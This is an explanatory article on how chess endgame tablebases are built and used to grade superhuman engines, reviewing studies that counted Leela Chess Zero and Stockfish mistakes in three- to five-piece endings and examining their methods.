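# Measuring superhuman chess engine errors against endgame tablebases

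## How endgame tablebases work and how they grade an engine's move

Chess engines, which are programs that choose chess moves, now play far better than any human. An endgame tablebase is a database that holds the exact result, under perfect play by both sides, of every legal position with a given small set of pieces. Because the results are exact, researchers can use a tablebase to find positions in which even a superhuman engine plays a wrong move.

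Outside the tablebases, nobody can grade a superhuman engine's moves with certainty. No human plays well enough to judge them, and a second engine, or the same engine with more time, can assess them but may also be wrong. Engines certainly make mistakes. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that when an engine plays against itself, White wins some games and Black wins others. Perfect play from the starting position would always give the same result, so at least some of those games must contain errors, but the final score does not show which moves were wrong.

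No program can follow every line of play in chess to the end, because there are too many. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) estimates at least 10^123 from the starting position, assuming about 35 legal moves at each turn and games of 80 plies (a ply is one move by one player). When only a few pieces are left, though, there are few enough positions for a computer to determine the result of every one by working backward from the end of the game.

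### Building a table backwards from checkmate

The Chess Programming Wiki, following a 1986 paper by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, describes retrograde analysis as the basic algorithm for constructing tablebases. King and rook against king is a good example because it is small and White nearly always wins. It is usually written KRk, with White's pieces in capitals and Black's in lower case.

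The generating program first lists every legal arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Haque's version treats an arrangement as legal if each side has exactly one king, no pawn stands on the first or last rank, and the side to move cannot capture the enemy king. Some of these arrangements could never arise in a real game. Mirror images and rotations count only once, which leaves about 50,000 positions for KRk.

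Next the program marks every position in which Black is checkmated. One of these has the black king on a7, the white king on c7 and the rook on a1. The rook gives check along the a-file, and the white king guards b6, b7 and b8. The program labels this position "lost in 0".

The program then takes back a white move. It labels a position "won in 1" if White is to move and has at least one move that gives checkmate. The example position would get this label if the rook were on b1 instead of a1 and it were White's turn.

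Taking back a black move requires a stricter test. White needs only one winning move, but a position with Black to move is labeled "lost in 2" only when every legal move leads to a position already marked as a win for White. For example, with the white king on c7, the rook on b1 and the black king on a8, Black's only legal move is king to a7, and White then mates by moving the rook to a1. Black is therefore lost in 2. If the white king is on c6 instead and it is White's turn, White can reach that position by moving the king to c7. White has no mate in one, so this earlier position is labeled "won in 3".

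The whole procedure repeats these two tests. Write L(0) for the set of checkmates. Then:

- for odd n, W(n) is the set of unlabelled positions with White to move and at least one move into L(n − 1);
- for even n above zero, L(n) is the set of unlabelled positions with Black to move in which Black has a legal move and every such move leads into W(1), W(3), ..., W(n − 1).

The number n is the distance to mate when White takes the shortest route and Black the longest. In KRk, the longest wins take 16 moves, or 31 plies with White to move, and the process stops there. When neither side can force mate from any unlabeled position, all the unlabeled positions are draws.

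Koistinen and syzygy (2026), in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, discuss the main loop of a current generator on the programmers' forum TalkChess. Ronald de Man, who posts there as syzygy, wrote the generator. The loop alternates between wins and losses in the same way, for both colours, but counts the distance to a capture or pawn move instead of the distance to mate. Finding the losses takes extra work because the program first collects candidates by taking back moves from known wins, then checks that every reply in each candidate still loses.

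A capture leads to a position in a table with fewer pieces, so the generator must already have that table's results. If Black can take an undefended rook in KRk, for example, only the two kings remain and the game is a draw. Pawns add promotions, which change the pieces without reducing their number. Lichess' *Op1*, a post on the free chess server Lichess, reports that a generator needs 175 different eight-piece endings to solve king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn correctly. Allowing promotion only to a queen would cut the number to 8, but a few positions would get the wrong result because sometimes the only good move is to promote to a rook, bishop or knight.

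In KRk, Haque reports wins for White in 94.4% of positions and draws in 5.6%. The draws are positions in which Black can take the rook at once, or in which Black has no legal move but is not in check (stalemate). The generator proves each result by exhaustion rather than estimating who stands better, so its output is as reliable as the program itself, which programmers can also check. When de Man built the table for four knights against two rooks, its statistics matched those from an earlier generator by Marc Bourzutschky.

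### What the tables store, and when a win counts

The simplest tables store only whether a position is a win, draw or loss, often shortened to WDL. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King)* notes that a table may also include the depth of the win. There are several ways to measure that depth.

Distance to mate (DTM) is the number of plies to checkmate when the winner mates as fast as possible and the loser delays as long as possible. Distance to conversion (DTC) counts plies only until a winning capture or promotion, and distance to zeroing (DTZ) only until the next capture or pawn move of any kind. The best move in a position can depend on which measure is used. Suppose White can either take a rook now and mate on the third move, or ignore the rook and mate on the second. Both choices win, but the quicker mate is better by DTM and the capture is better by DTZ.

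DTZ is useful because of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty consecutive moves (100 plies in all) with no capture or pawn move. Either event resets the count to zero, hence the name "zeroing". A player who heads for the shortest mate may reach the fifty-move limit first, but following DTZ will reach the next reset in time if that is possible. DTZ50 is the same measure with the rule in force.

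Some forced wins take far longer than the fifty-move rule allows. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof describes a seven-piece position in which Black can hold out for 1,034 plies before White makes a winning capture. White would win this position without the rule, which makes it a draw. Chess programmers call this a cursed win. FIDE, the governing body of chess, once allowed extra moves in certain endings to accommodate such long wins, but withdrew the exceptions in 1992.

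Whether a position is a win can therefore depend on how many plies have passed since the last capture or pawn move, which a diagram of the board does not show. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) sets this count to zero in every test position. With four pieces or fewer, that removes the problem, because the longest forced mate takes 43 moves. With five or more pieces, the problem can remain, so a test has to specify which kind of win it counts.

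### How far the tables reach

Each added piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly 100 or more. The piece counts in the table below include both kings. The last column gives the size in Syzygy, de Man's compressed format, which is the one engines use most often.

| Pieces | Separate tables | Legal positions | Size (Syzygy format) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 368,079 | 26 KB |
| 4 | 30 | 125,246,598 | 4.3 MB |
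| 5 | 110 | 25,912,594,054 | 980 MB |
| 6 | 365 | 3,787,154,440,416 | 160 GB |
| 7 | 1,001 | 423,836,835,667,331 | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 2,520 | about 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.5 to 2 PB (estimate) |

A group in Moscow had solved almost all seven-piece positions by 2012, leaving out some very one-sided endings. Bojun Guo and de Man finished the first complete set in August 2018. According to revoof, Guo used two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. The finished files need only about 0.35 bits per position because neighbouring positions often have the same result.

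Nobody has completed the eight-piece set, but by February 2026 Lichess had published 63 TiB of tables, which Bourzutschky generated and Niklas Fiekas helped to put online. They cover positions with at least one "opposing pair", a white pawn and a black pawn that face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote until there is a capture. Only a capture can break up the pair, and every capture leads to a seven-piece position that has already been solved. The generator can therefore skip the huge pawnless tables that a full solution would need first.

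The partial set holds about 5 × 10^14 positions, or 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions. Yet about half of the eight-piece endings in practical games are in it, because the game begins with eight opposing pawn pairs and at least one of them tends to survive. Lichess says the full set is "not on the horizon".

De Man's own forecast is similar. In the May 2026 posts that open the TalkChess thread, de Man, posting as syzygy, presents a generator that can in principle build any pawnless eight-piece table on ordinary hardware with 128 GB of memory, and reports the first two tables. He does not expect the full set before the end of 2030, partly because of the time it would take. At a month per table, a single machine would need more than 60 years for the 792 tables with exactly one pawn, and "many decades" for the whole project. Many machines could share that work. De Man worries more about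 storage, because somebody has to host about 2 petabytes of files, although Koistinen offered in reply to do so.

Exact grading currently covers every kind of position only up to seven pieces. The main engine studies stop at five because running an engine on millions of positions takes far longer than looking up the answers.

### Grading a move

To grade an engine, a researcher gives it a position, records the move it chooses, and looks up the position before and after that move. Programmers call each lookup a probe. The probing code checks that the position is legal, converts it into an index number, and reads the entry stored there.

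A mistake is a move that worsens the exact result by turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Let v(p) be +1, 0 or −1 if the player to move in position p wins, draws or loses. If a move leads from p to position q, where the opponent is to move, its result for the player who made it is −v(q), so the move is a mistake when −v(q) < v(p). No move in a lost position can be a mistake, and Haque and Sadmine et al. both exclude such positions.

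In the KRk position from earlier, the white king is on c6, the rook is on b1, the black king is on a8, and it is White's move. King to c7 mates in 3 plies. Rook to b2 wastes time, but White still wins, so it is not a mistake. Rook to b7 is a mistake because it stalemates Black, and so is rook to b8, because the black king can take the rook.

This definition does not penalize an engine for failing to make progress. An engine could shuffle its rook up and down a safe file and keep a theoretical win on every move without ever making a mistake. In a real game, the fifty-move rule would eventually let its opponent claim a draw. Tests that look at one move at a time, with the fifty-move count at zero, cannot detect this failure because they only measure whether a move gives up a win or a draw.

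The error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of positions tested, and it depends heavily on which positions are included. In many positions every legal move leads to the same result, so even a player choosing at random would make no mistakes. A multi-outcome position is one whose legal moves lead to at least two different exact results. Suppose an engine makes 4 mistakes in 1,000 positions, of which 400 are multi-outcome. Its error rate is 0.4% over the full set and 1% over the multi-outcome positions.

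Haque tests only multi-outcome positions. Sadmine and colleagues describe no such filter, and their material includes 52,234 positions of king and bishop against king, which is always a draw. Filtering makes little difference in KRk, where they list 24,755 won or drawn positions and Haque counts 24,692. It can matter much more in other endings, so an error rate means little without a description of the positions tested.

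Haque also sorts positions by decision depth, or how far ahead the consequences of a move lie. In a won position, this is the distance to mate, which is 3 in the rook example. In a drawn position with losing moves, it is the longest distance to mate after any of those moves.

The thesis illustrates the drawn case with a queen-against-queen endgame. White has a king on h6 and a queen on a7, which checks the black king on a1. Black also has a queen on b5. Black has five legal moves. Moving the king to b1 or b2 draws. Blocking the check with the queen on a4, a5 or a6 loses, because White takes the queen and goes on to mate the bare king. The distances to mate after these three moves are 15, 15 and 17 plies, so the decision depth is max(15, 15, 17) = 17.

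Haque and colleagues call decision depth a rough measure of difficulty, and this example shows why. Mate is 17 plies away, but Black loses the queen on the next ply, which any beginner would notice. A high decision depth means that the proof of an error is long, but the error may still be easy to avoid.

### How the engines choose their moves

The studies grade two open-source engines that work very differently. Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Stockfish comes from the older tradition of fast calculation, as did Deep Blue.

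Lc0 uses a large neural network with two main outputs, called heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at the best move. The value head estimates the expected result of the position. An engine can play without looking ahead by choosing the move with the highest probability from the policy head. This is called its raw policy.

Normally Lc0 adds Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time:

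1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree. At each step it favours moves that have scored well so far, or that have a high policy probability and few visits.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it.
3. It passes the value estimate back up the path and updates the average score of every move along the way.

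After a fixed number of simulations (the search budget), the program plays the move with the most visits. A strong first guess greatly reduces the search needed, while a bad one can send most of the simulations down the wrong branch.

The network learns from games that the engine plays against itself. Training pushes the policy head towards the moves the search favoured and the value head towards the final results of the games. This rewards general playing strength but does not require the right answer in every legal position, and endgames that are rare in self-play have little influence on the training.

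Stockfish uses alpha-beta search. In principle, a program could find the best move by examining every line to a certain depth, assuming that each side always picks its best option. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer while examining fewer positions. Suppose the program has found a move for White that keeps the game level. If it then finds that a second move lets Black win a rook, it can reject that move without examining Black's other replies, because they cannot make the move any better for White. With b legal moves per turn and a depth of d plies, the full search examines about b^d positions, while alpha-beta search examines about b^(d/2) in the best case. For 35 moves and 8 plies, those figures are 2.3 trillion and 1.5 million.

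These cuts never change the answer. Stockfish also skips or shortens lines that look unpromising, and those cuts can be wrong. It must also estimate who stands better in the positions where its search stops. Since version 12, it has used a small neural network called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network) to do this. NNUE has only four layers and runs quickly on an ordinary processor, so Stockfish can examine far more positions than Lc0 in the same time, though it judges each one more crudely.

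Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other. Haque's stronger Lc0 network had a self-play Elo rating of 3,062, which Haque and colleagues describe as superhuman.

Either engine would play perfectly if its search could follow every relevant line to the end of the game. But the search stops early, and a network has to estimate the outcome. This happens even in an ending as simple as KRk, where mate can be 31 plies away.

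Engines can also consult a tablebase during play instead of relying on an estimate. Stockfish users enable this by setting SyzygyPath to the location of the Syzygy files. The engine then reads the WDL files throughout its search to decide which endings to aim for, and uses the DTZ files to finish the game once such an ending is on the board. A fair test has to switch this off, since otherwise the engine would be using the same data that grades its moves. The resulting error rates measure only the network and the search, and an engine with the right tables loaded would not make most of these mistakes in a real game.

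## Leela Chess Zero tested on complete sets of endgame positions

In 2021 Rejwana Haque, then a master's student at the University of Alberta, graded Lc0's moves in nine endings with three or four pieces and in a sample of positions from a tenth ending. With the stronger of two networks and 1,600 simulations per move, Lc0 made 89 mistakes in about 20.6 million four-piece positions. Haque's thesis covers all ten endings, and a shorter conference paper by Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller covers the first nine.

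### Building the test sets

Tablebase files use compressed indexes designed for looking up one position at a time, so a program cannot simply read through them in order. Haque generated the positions separately, using a method by Kirill Kryukov, and looked up each one in the Syzygy tables and in Gaviota, a free set that stores distance to mate. The resulting database lists the winning, drawing and losing moves in every position, so Haque could grade an engine's move by checking which list it was on.

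As in the KRk table, mirrored and rotated copies of a position count only once, and so do copies with the colours swapped. Positions with pawns have fewer such duplicates, because pawns move in only one direction, so rotating the board changes the position. This is one reason king and pawn against king and rook (KPkr) has more than twice as many test positions as king and rook against king and rook (KRkr).

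Haque excluded two of the five three-piece endings because a lone bishop or knight cannot force mate. For four-piece endings, Haque required two pieces on each side and a reasonable number of wins for both sides. Six of the 30 qualified: KQkq, KQkr, KRkr, KPkp, KPkq and KPkr. The selection leaves out every ending with three pieces against a bare king, although the paper describes it as all the nontrivial endings. One of the omitted endings is king, bishop and knight against king, a mate that human players find hard.

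For each ending, Haque kept only the multi-outcome positions that were won or drawn. Each position counts once, however rarely it would come up in a game, and some have an obvious answer, such as taking an undefended queen. The error rate on such a set can differ a lot from the rate in endings that players reach in games.

### The engine settings and the two networks

Haque ran version 0.27 of Lc0 with a single search thread, because with several threads Lc0 can choose different moves on different runs. Haque also switched off smart pruning, a shortcut that stops giving simulations to unpromising moves. This makes the search follow AlphaZero's rule more closely, but Lc0 normally plays with smart pruning on. Haque did not measure how much this setting affects the number of mistakes.

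Lc0 analysed each position four times, once with the raw policy (no search) and then with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Haque chose these small budgets because computing time was limited. They were meant to be half, equal to and double the 800 simulations per move that Lc0 used to generate its training games. However, *End of era* (crem, 2019), the blog post that announced the training run, described a variable budget, with Lc0 searching less in obvious positions and more in complicated ones, but about the same amount on average as before.

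Both networks come from that run, called T60, which began in July 2019 and had produced more than 10,000 snapshots by October 2021. The weak network is a snapshot from only 60 updates after random play, with a self-play Elo rating of 1,717. The strong network, rated 3,062, was the best T60 snapshot up to 2 May 2021. A gap of 1,345 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of more than 99.9% for the stronger side.

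The two networks also differ in size. The weak one has 24 blocks (groups of layers) with 320 filters each, while the strong one has 30 blocks with 384 filters each, which gives it roughly 1.8 times as many weights. Comparing them therefore measures the combined effect of more training and larger size.

It is also unclear whether the networks learned their endgames purely from self-play. *TB Rescoring* (killrducky, 2018) describes a trial in an earlier training run that used tablebases to correct the results of training games. Whenever a capture or pawn move left five or fewer pieces, the project's server looked up the position and assigned its exact result to the earlier positions instead of the game's actual result. The aim was to make the value head more accurate. crem listed only the changes from the run before T60, so T60 may or may not have used this correction too. If it did, part of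 the strong network's endgame skill came from the kind of data that Haque used to grade it.

### Mistakes with three and four pieces

The table below gives the number of mistakes that Haque counted with the strong network. The totals are sums of those counts.

| Ending | Positions tested | Raw policy | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPk | 8,596 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
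| KQk | 20,743 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KRk | 24,692 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Three-piece total** | **54,031** | **5** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| KQkq | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| KQkr | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| KRkr | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KPkp | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| KPkq | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| KPkr | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
| **Four-piece total** | **20,633,233** | **47,581** | **714** | **249** | **89** |

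With three pieces, the strong network made almost no mistakes without search and none with 400 or more simulations. With four pieces, its raw policy chose a wrong move in about 1 in 434 positions. Searching with 400 simulations reduced that to 1 in 29,000, and 1,600 simulations to 1 in 232,000.

KPkp, in which each side has a king and a pawn, makes up 23% of the four-piece positions but 58% of the mistakes left after 1,600 simulations. Promotion may be part of the reason. Either pawn can become a queen after a few moves, so the right choice can depend on a queen ending that has not yet arisen. But search removed nearly all the mistakes in KPkq, another ending with a pawn, where the raw policy made 6,132 mistakes and only 13 remained after 400 simulations.

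The weak network did far worse on the same positions:

| Ending | Raw policy | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPk | 390 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| KQk | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KRk | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Three-piece total** | **568** | **13** | **0** | **0** |
| KQkq | 175,623 | 12,740 | 8,999 | 4,429 |
| KQkr | 141,104 | 3,750 | 2,562 | 1,547 |
| KRkr | 177,263 | 6,097 | 1,717 | 644 |
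| KPkp | 474,896 | 41,763 | 28,678 | 19,066 |
| KPkq | 449,807 | 46,981 | 27,395 | 18,756 |
| KPkr | 643,187 | 60,605 | 46,308 | 35,549 |
| **Four-piece total** | **2,061,880** | **171,936** | **115,659** | **79,991** |

Without search, the weak network made mistakes in 10% of the four-piece positions, 43 times as often as the strong one. In a later talk, Haque and colleagues said the strong network reduced mistakes by a factor of 20 to 80. That range fits five of the six endings, but in KRkr the factor was about 700.

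Search did not fully make up for a weak network. Across the six four-piece endings, the weak network with 1,600 simulations made more mistakes in total than the strong network with no search. The weak network did better only in KQkr and, by a small margin, in KPkp.

Search also helps more when the network is better trained. Adding 400 simulations cut the weak network's four-piece mistakes 12-fold and the strong network's 67-fold. Haque attributes this to the policy's role in guiding the search, although a better value head would help too.

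In 19 of the four-piece positions (17 in KPkp and 2 in KPkr), the strong network's raw policy chose the right move, but the search chose a wrong one at all three budgets. These positions account for about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 simulations. The value head caused these mistakes by overrating the position after a wrong move or underrating the position after the right one.

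### The five-piece sample

For a harder test, Haque chose king, queen and rook against king and queen (KQRkq). It has no pawns, and mate can be up to 131 plies away. Testing every position was impractical because the four settings together had taken 30 days on KQkq, and at the same speed KQRkq would have taken more than three years.

Haque instead drew a random 1% of the 204,911,280 unique arrangements of the pieces. Of the 2,049,112 arrangements drawn, 1,214,165 were legal. The same filter as before left 830,716 positions, made up of 683,022 wins and 147,694 draws. Only the strong network took this test. Its error rates were:

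| Search budget | Won positions | Drawn positions | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw policy | 1.137% | 5.186% | 1.857% |
| 400 simulations | 0.040% | 0.297% | 0.086% |
| 800 simulations | 0.025% | 0.170% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 simulations | 0.011% | 0.105% | 0.028% |

The last rate corresponds to about 230 mistakes in a sample, so the rate for the full ending could differ, but probably by no more than 0.004 percentage points.

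The fifty-move rule adds a little more uncertainty, because Haque does not specify whether cursed wins count as wins, and some of the longest wins in KQRkq could be cursed.

Haque's figures can also be used to calculate how much each doubling of the search helped, although the thesis does not do this. Dividing the four-piece totals shows that mistakes fell 2.9-fold from 400 to 800 simulations and 2.8-fold from 800 to 1,600. In KQRkq, the same two doublings cut the error rate only 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold. The weak network's mistakes on four pieces fell even less, about 1.5-fold and then 1.4-fold.

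These factors are averages over many positions, and they vary between endings. In KQkq, for example, mistakes fell from 36 to 24 and then to 6. Further doublings may not help as much, since the easier mistakes disappear first. In one KQRkq position, Lc0 needed more than 80,000 simulations to settle on a winning move.

Each doubling of the search budget helped less with five pieces than with four, so the ratio between their error rates grew. The KQRkq error rate was 8 times the four-piece average for the raw policy and about 65 times at 1,600 simulations. Haque concludes that performance gets worse as pieces are added, but the comparison is between one five-piece ending, chosen partly for its difficulty, and the average of six four-piece endings.

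KQRkq and KQkq are a closer match because they differ by only one rook. With the extra rook, the error rate was 12 times higher for the raw policy and about 95 times higher at 1,600 simulations. This supports the view that the added piece made the task harder, but a single pair of endings provides little evidence about positions with many more pieces.

### Won and drawn positions

In KQRkq, draws were much harder for Lc0 than wins. They made up 18% of the sample but accounted for about half of the raw policy's mistakes and two thirds of those left after 1,600 simulations. Haque reports that wins were usually harder in the four-piece endings, but this contrast appears to rest on misprints.

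The thesis and the paper both print a table with separate error rates for wins and draws, and two of its rows do not match the mistake counts. For KPkr, Haque gives an error rate of 0.41% in won positions at 400 simulations, which would mean thousands of mistakes, but the count for the whole ending is 196. For KPkq, the raw-policy error rates of 0.0012% for wins and 0.0029% for draws would mean at most 127 mistakes, but the count is 6,132.

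Both rows make sense if two slips occurred. The KPkq figures look like plain fractions that should have been multiplied by 100 to give percentages. The KPkr figures seem to alternate between wins and draws, so that half of them are in the wrong column. With these corrections, both rows agree with the counts at every budget, apart from one stray digit in the paper's KPkq row. The counts are the safer figures to rely on, and they lead to these raw-policy error rates:

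| Ending | Won positions | Drawn positions |
|---|---|---|
| KQkq | 0.296% | 0.027% |
| KQkr | 0.153% | 2.01% |
| KRkr | 0.023% | 0.004% |
| KPkp | 0.439% | 0.445% |
| KPkq | 0.118% | 0.294% |
| KPkr | 0.202% | 0.411% |

Draws were harder than wins in four of the six endings, including KQRkq, though the difference in KPkp was tiny. The gap was widest in KQkr, where draws are rare because the side with the queen nearly always wins.

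With search, the four-piece results show no clear difference between won and drawn positions. The corrected rates imply that 64 of the 89 mistakes at 1,600 simulations were in won positions and 25 in drawn ones, but the test also had about two and a half times as many wins as draws.

### Mistakes at different decision depths

Haque also sorted the strong network's mistakes by decision depth, to see whether Lc0 went wrong mainly when the consequences of a move were far away. For the raw policy, depth mattered less than the number of positions at that depth. The network made mistakes most often at depths with few positions, including some where mate was only a few moves away. This held in all six four-piece endings and in KQRkq.

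Some of this could be chance. If a depth has only 50 positions, a single mistake gives an error rate of 2%. But chance alone is unlikely to produce the same trend in seven endings.

Haque's explanation, that the network learns best from the kinds of position it sees most often, is plausible, but Haque did not test it directly. Haque counted the positions of each depth in the tablebase, but the network learned from games, which do not reach all legal positions equally often. A direct test would count the positions of each depth in the training games, which Haque leaves for future work.

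In KQkr, a search of 400 simulations removed every mistake at shallow depths, leaving only mistakes at greater depths. Haque and colleagues later gave the cutoff as a decision depth of 35, without naming the ending. Even a small search can reach a nearby mate, but it still depends on the value head when the mate is distant. The number of positions at each depth no longer made any difference.

This does not hold everywhere. In KQkq and KPkq, a few mistakes at shallow depths remained after 400 simulations. Even among deep positions, the error rate did not rise steadily with depth. In KQRkq it tended to be higher at greater depths, and larger searches corrected mistakes at all depths. Yet Lc0 chose a winning move in the longest win, 131 plies from mate, both with and without search. Mistakes are more likely to remain after a search when mate is distant, but distance alone does not make the right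 move hard to find.

### Tournament searches and newer networks

The largest budget in Haque's test is far below what Lc0 uses in serious competition. According to Leela Chess Zero's published settings for the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a tournament between programs, a development version of Lc0 0.27 ran on four graphics processors in Season 20. Smart pruning could not end a search early until Lc0 had processed 300 batches of up to 320 positions each. Full batches would total 96,000 positions, 60 times the largest budget in the test.

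The tournament version also used a different type of network, called a "J" network, which Lc0's developers trained on the game records of T networks such as T60. Haque describes the J networks as stronger. The mistake counts therefore apply to a superhuman network with a very short search, and Lc0 at full tournament strength would probably make fewer mistakes.

Lc0 has changed considerably since 2021, and by TCEC Season 26, in 2024, it was using a transformer network called BT4. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), BT4 plays at grandmaster level with its raw policy alone. That study tested it without search on Lichess puzzles with a forced mate, using 20,000 positions for each length from one to four moves and 5,000 for mate in five. These puzzles measure something different from Haque's test, because a player who misses a quick mate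 may still have a won position.

No published study seems to have repeated Haque's test with a network from 2025 or 2026. The research group behind it has turned to other work, and the University of Alberta lists the Leela endgame project on its *Currently on Hold / Previous and Future Research* page. It is unknown how many of the 47,581 raw-policy mistakes a newer network would still make.

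## Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero compared on the same endgames

In 2023 the same research group ran Stockfish 15.1 and Lc0 0.29 on a shared set of endgame positions. Without search, Lc0 made somewhat fewer mistakes overall. But the better engine varied by ending, and the settings did not give the two engines equal conditions.

### Mistakes without search

Sadmine and colleagues tested four three-piece endings, seven four-piece endings and six five-piece endings. The three-piece endings have a queen, rook, bishop or knight against a bare king. Besides the kings, each side has one piece or pawn in the four-piece endings, while White has two pieces and Black has a pawn in the five-piece endings. They used a random 1% of the positions in each five-piece ending and tested about 18.4 million positions in total, excluding lost ones.

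Stockfish's error rate was 1.47% in won positions and 1.67% in drawn ones. Lc0's rates were 1.32% and 1.07%. Adding up the published counts by number of pieces gives a less uniform picture:

| Pieces | Exact result | Positions | Stockfish | Lc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Won | 40,040 | 0.05% | 0.49% |
| 3 | Drawn | 111,732 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Won | 5,689,352 | 1.57% | 0.93% |
| 4 | Drawn | 4,258,884 | 1.36% | 0.81% |
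| 5 | Won | 6,694,730 | 1.40% | 1.66% |
| 5 | Drawn | 1,580,505 | 2.61% | 1.86% |

Lc0's overall lead in won positions depends on how heavily the five-piece endings are weighted. Each position in a 1% sample represents about 100 positions in the full ending, but the overall rates give it the same weight as a single four-piece position. If the five-piece samples are weighted 100 times as heavily, Stockfish has the lower error rate in won positions, at about 1.40% against 1.65% for Lc0. Lc0 still has the lower error rate in drawn positions.

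The differences between endings are much larger than the difference between the overall rates:

| Ending | Stockfish, won | Lc0, won | Stockfish, drawn | Lc0, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQkb | 0.11% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.24% |
| KQkq | 1.93% | 1.57% | 0.69% | 0.52% |
| KQkr | 0.96% | 0.79% | 9.65% | 4.60% |
| KRkr | 1.63% | 0.23% | 0.86% | 0.39% |
| KPkp | 1.60% | 1.82% | 3.38% | 1.44% |
| KRkp | 3.56% | 1.17% | 4.12% | 3.14% |
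| KQkp | 0.46% | 0.82% | 1.47% | 0.94% |
| KQBkp | 0.40% | 1.14% | 0.09% | 0.62% |
| KQNkp | 0.62% | 1.04% | 0.19% | 0.78% |
| KQRkp | 0.26% | 1.14% | 0.54% | 3.44% |
| KRBkp | 0.92% | 1.29% | 1.35% | 1.16% |
| KRNkp | 1.49% | 1.78% | 1.77% | 2.19% |
| KBNkp | 4.34% | 3.36% | 7.50% | 3.55% |

Both engines did worst in drawn KQkr positions, where Stockfish chose a losing move almost one time in ten. Such draws are rare, and the test included only 49,184 of them.

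King, bishop and knight against king and pawn (KBNkp) was hard for both engines in both won and drawn positions. This is probably because White needs both pieces to force mate, so losing either one usually throws away the win. This ending accounts for 62% of Stockfish's five-piece mistakes. In the other five endings, Stockfish had a lower combined error rate than Leela in both won and drawn positions.

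Stockfish did far better than Lc0 in the ending of queen and rook against pawn (KQRkp), especially in drawn positions. Lc0's whole advantage in won four-piece positions came from the two rook endings, KRkr and KRkp. In the other five endings combined, Lc0 made slightly more mistakes than Stockfish (37,996 against 36,826).

Sadmine and colleagues conclude that won positions are easier for Stockfish and drawn positions are easier for Lc0. The conclusion about Lc0 is doubtful, because its error rate was higher in drawn positions than in won ones in 7 of the 13 endings with four or five pieces. Its low average error rate in drawn positions comes mostly from KQkq and KRkr, which supply more than half of all the drawn positions. Many of the drawn positions in these two endings may have no losing move, since the test did not filter out such positions.

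### What "raw policy" can mean for Stockfish

Unlike Lc0, Stockfish has no policy head. According to Stockfish's documentation, its network, NNUE, assigns values to positions. To get a move from NNUE alone, a program has to try each legal move and compare the values of the resulting positions.

Sadmine and colleagues do not explain how they obtained a policy move from Stockfish. The simplest way is to search to depth 1. In a log posted in TalkChess' *Stockfish 15.1 is ready* (2022), a depth-1 search of the starting position takes 20 nodes, which equals the number of legal moves White has there. A limit of one node would probably produce the same choice, because the source code of Stockfish (2022) applies the limit only after depth 1 is finished.

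Even at depth 1, Stockfish does more than compare network outputs. It follows the depth-1 search with a quiescence search, which plays out captures and a few other forcing moves so that Stockfish does not evaluate a position in the middle of an exchange.

The test therefore seems to have compared a first guess by Lc0 with a short lookahead by Stockfish. The choice of method can affect playing strength. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested both methods with one Lc0 network, T82, and no further search, and reports a rating of 2,292 Elo when the policy head chose the moves and 2,418 when the value head did. Using Lc0's value head on the position after each legal move would have matched Stockfish's task more closely and might have increased Lc0's lead.

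### The 2850 Elo setting

Sadmine and colleagues wanted engines of similar strength. They chose a rating of 2850 for both because it was the highest that Stockfish offered. But that limit applies only to an optional setting that weakens Stockfish. Its developers report that, at full strength, version 15.1 had a rating above 4000 on some lists.

The handicap works by choosing worse moves on purpose. As Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, the engine converts the Elo setting into a skill level from 0 to 20, finds at least four candidate moves, and adds a partly random bonus to the weaker ones. The conversion formula in the source code is:

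level = ((Elo − 1346.6) / 143.4)^(1/0.806)

For 2850 this gives a level of about 18.5. Suppose three of the four candidate moves each score exactly one pawn below the best move, in the engine's internal units. At level 18.5, the selection rule would pick one of those three about 22% of the time. It would never pick a move more than about 1.8 pawns below the best, so it would not pick one that the engine evaluates as losing a rook, but it could still turn a narrow win into a draw.

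The engine normally makes this choice when it reaches depth 19, but the code also applies the rule if the search ends earlier, so a depth-1 or 400-node search would also be affected. Looking for four good moves also leaves less effort for finding the best one. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports a loss of about 199 Elo for version 15.1 in timed games.

This happens only if the user turns on a separate option, UCI_LimitStrength, which is off by default. Sadmine and colleagues do not report whether they turned it on. The 2850 setting had no effect if they left it off, but if they turned it on, some of Stockfish's mistakes were deliberate and are not evidence about its network.

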